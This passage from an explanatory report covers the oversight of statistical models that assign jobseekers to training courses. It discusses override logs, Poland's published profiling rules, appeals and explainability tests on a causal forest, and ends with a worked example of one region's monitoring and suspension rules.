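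Nobody can tell from the log whether the overrides were right. If 80 per cent of the clients whom caseworkers excuse from a course find work, against 60 per cent of those who attend, the caseworkers may have excused people with job offers, or confident people who would have gained a lot from the course.

The log can improve the test described earlier, which allows overrides for only a random half of clients. If caseworkers also record whom they would have overridden in the other half, the service can compare the marked clients in the two halves. If they mark a fifth of their clients, the margin of error is less than half of what it would be if the service divided the overall difference by the share overridden. The comparison works only if caseworkers mark clients with equal care in both halves, even where their marks don't change the assignment. The service should also allow overrides based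 on plain facts in both halves, so that nobody has to attend a course that clashes with a new job for the sake of an experiment.

### Published rules, limits and appeals

In Poland, publishing the rules of a profiling system helped people understand it and helped some to game it. Job centres used a computer-based interview to put unemployed people into one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, puts the shares in each profile at 2, 65 and 33 per cent. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people could not challenge the result or ask for a human to intervene. Panoptykon, a digital rights organisation, used freedom-of-information law, and in one dispute the courts, to obtain the questions and scoring rules, which it then published.

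A short rule is easier to read but easier to game, particularly if it depends on what people say about themselves. An office can reduce this risk by using facts it can check, such as age and employment history. Publishing a rule also doesn't let outsiders judge the statistics behind it. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), note that restricted access to algorithms often makes it impossible to know whether their developers used reliable data or applied the models correctly. A jobseeker can read in a published rule that people over 50 get no course, but needs the evaluation behind it to know whether that is sensible.

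Limits on use deal with changes in who the clients are. When a factory closes, an office may register hundreds of people unlike anyone in its records. Analysts can spot this within days by comparing new clients with the data behind the model, long before anyone knows whether the courses helped. This comparison can't reveal a change that leaves clients' records looking the same. If the main employer of people with forklift certificates leaves town, the forklift course may lose most of its value for the same sort of client, and analysts can detect this only from new outcomes.

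Appeals protect people whose cases were decided wrongly, as long as the official who hears the appeal can change the result. Where places are scarce, the office needs to reserve some for successful appellants. Otherwise, it can only give them places by taking them from other people. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the office should also search its records for the same error, to help people who did not appeal.

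### What overseers need to see in a causal model

The people who carry out these checks need different information about the model. In their Australian case study, Rehill and Biddle used existing tools to try to make the model usable for analysts and officials and to provide accountability to the people affected, but mostly failed.

The study is presented as being about a higher school-leaving age, but its model, a causal forest of 50,000 trees, estimates the effect on income of one more year of education of any kind. A year forced on a reluctant 16-year-old might be worth much more or less than a year at university, so a minister would need to know what the model estimates before using the figure. The survey contained nearly 7,000 possible variables, but the analysis kept only 34, such as date of birth and parents' occupations, because education might have influenced the rest.

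They first tried SHAP, a tool built for predictive models, which divides each estimate among the person's characteristics. For one man born in 1963, the estimated gain was almost double the average. SHAP attributed this largely to his age and sex, and showed that having left home at 15 lowered the estimate slightly.

An explanation like this has several weaknesses as an answer to a refused jobseeker. The software's maintainers are unsure whether SHAP is valid for a causal forest, whose trees only set the weights on other people's records. The tool also explains only one of the models involved. If the model of who stays in education is wrong, the estimated effect may be wrong too, and the explanation could still look reasonable. The explanation also does not show what an official concluded from the estimate, which matters when the official makes the decision.

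Rehill and Biddle also measured how often the forest split people on each characteristic, giving more weight to splits near the top of a tree. Date of birth accounted for 52 per cent of the weighted total and sex for 8 per cent. An analyst can use this measure to spot a variable that should not be in the model, but not to tell who gains more or whether the model treats anyone unjustly. A better test for predictive models is to scramble the values of a characteristic and see how much less accurate the predictions become. This test is much harder to apply to estimates of treatment effects, because there are no true effects to compare them with.

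A simpler summary can mislead. In the straight-line model that the two researchers fitted to the scores, women gained $2,954 less than men from each year of education, and people born later gained less than those born earlier. SHAP had suggested that gains were highest in middle age, a pattern that a straight line cannot show.

Replacing the large forest with a single tree made the model readable, but the tree's estimates differed from the forest's by over 50 per cent on average. A tree trained to imitate the forest did much better, about as well as a forest of 100 trees. In a later analysis of the gain from a bachelor's degree, with 7,874 people, the ordinary single tree's estimates differed from the forest's by 107 per cent on average, and the imitating tree again did much better. These figures measure distance from the large forest's estimates, which may themselves be wrong.

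The loss may be smaller for an assignment rule, because a tree can put people on the right side of a cut-off even if its estimates are poor. The readable trees in the Flemish and Swiss studies kept most of the estimated improvement.

The most useful tools for an analyst were tests designed for causal models. Rehill and Biddle randomly shuffled years of education among the people in the survey, which should make the estimated effect disappear. It fell from $5,753 to $9. When they shuffled incomes instead, the estimate was −$716, which was not significantly different from zero but suggested that the model of who gets more education fitted less well. An outside evaluator could run the same tests on an employment office's model without understanding any of its trees.

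They also see a possible conflict between usability and accountability. If an official relies only on a short summary of a model, outsiders can hold her to account by checking that summary, but they have to understand more of the model as she draws more detail from it. An office that assigns people by a published tree avoids much of this conflict, since the caseworker and the client can read the same rule. The client also needs to see which facts about her the office entered, and the analysts need the test results and the number of comparable people behind each branch.

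### One region's second year

Suppose the region with 20,000 jobseekers and 8,000 places has adopted a short, published decision tree, with a lottery for a tenth of its clients. It holds another 200 places for appeals, and caseworkers may excuse people for reasons the office can check. The first clients' results arrive in the rule's second year. The regional assembly set the conditions for suspension in advance, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

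| When | Who checks | What they check | What suspends the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Regional assembly | The aim, the text of the rule and an independent test of it | The rule cannot start without a vote |
| Every week | Appeals officers | Objections from clients | A data fault that changes more than 1% of assignments |
| Every month | The service's analysts | Whether new clients resemble those in the data | Fewer than 100 comparable people with or without the course (for that group only) |
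| Every quarter | Managers from another office | The override log | Caseworkers override more than a third of assignments |
| Every December | Independent evaluator | Results of the lottery | An effect clearly below 4 points, the level at which the course covers its cost, or clearly smaller gains for the people the rule favours |

In March a factory closes and 500 machinists aged over 50 register. The analysts find only 30 similar people in the data who took the course, so they suspend the rule for this group. Caseworkers excuse those who cannot attend, and the office uses a lottery to decide which of the others take the course. The lottery also begins to provide the missing data on this group.

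In May the appeals officers uphold eight complaints from people with foreign diplomas whom the database had recorded as having no schooling. The analysts search for the same fault and find that it has changed 150 of the 8,000 assignments made since January, or nearly 2 per cent. The service suspends the rule for two weeks to repair the records. Ninety people who should have had a place, many of whom never complained, get one from the reserve. The 60 who got a place because of the fault keep it.

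In July the managers reading the override log see that caseworkers in one town have excused 30 per cent of minority-language speakers, compared with 10 per cent of other clients. The caseworkers' written reason is nearly always that the teacher speaks only the majority language. The rule stays in force because caseworkers have overridden far fewer than a third of assignments. The service hires an interpreter, and the managers check in the next quarter whether the gap has closed.

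In December the evaluator reports on the first year's lottery. A year after the draw, 56 per cent of the 800 people who got a place are in work, compared with 50 per cent of the 1,200 who did not. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5), less than the 10 the assembly had expected. The estimate is 7 points for people the rule would have chosen and about 5 for the others, but the margin of error on that difference is 9 points either way.

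This does not meet the condition for suspension, though it gives little support to the ranking. The evaluator asks the assembly to double the size of the lottery. That will lead to the loss of some jobs if the ranking works, and very few if it does not.

The assembly also has to decide what would replace the rule if a later result led to its suspension. In Flanders, caseworkers' choices did no better than a lottery, so drawing lots among the people caseworkers have not excused might work as well as returning to those choices. It would also give the evaluator the data to build a better rule.
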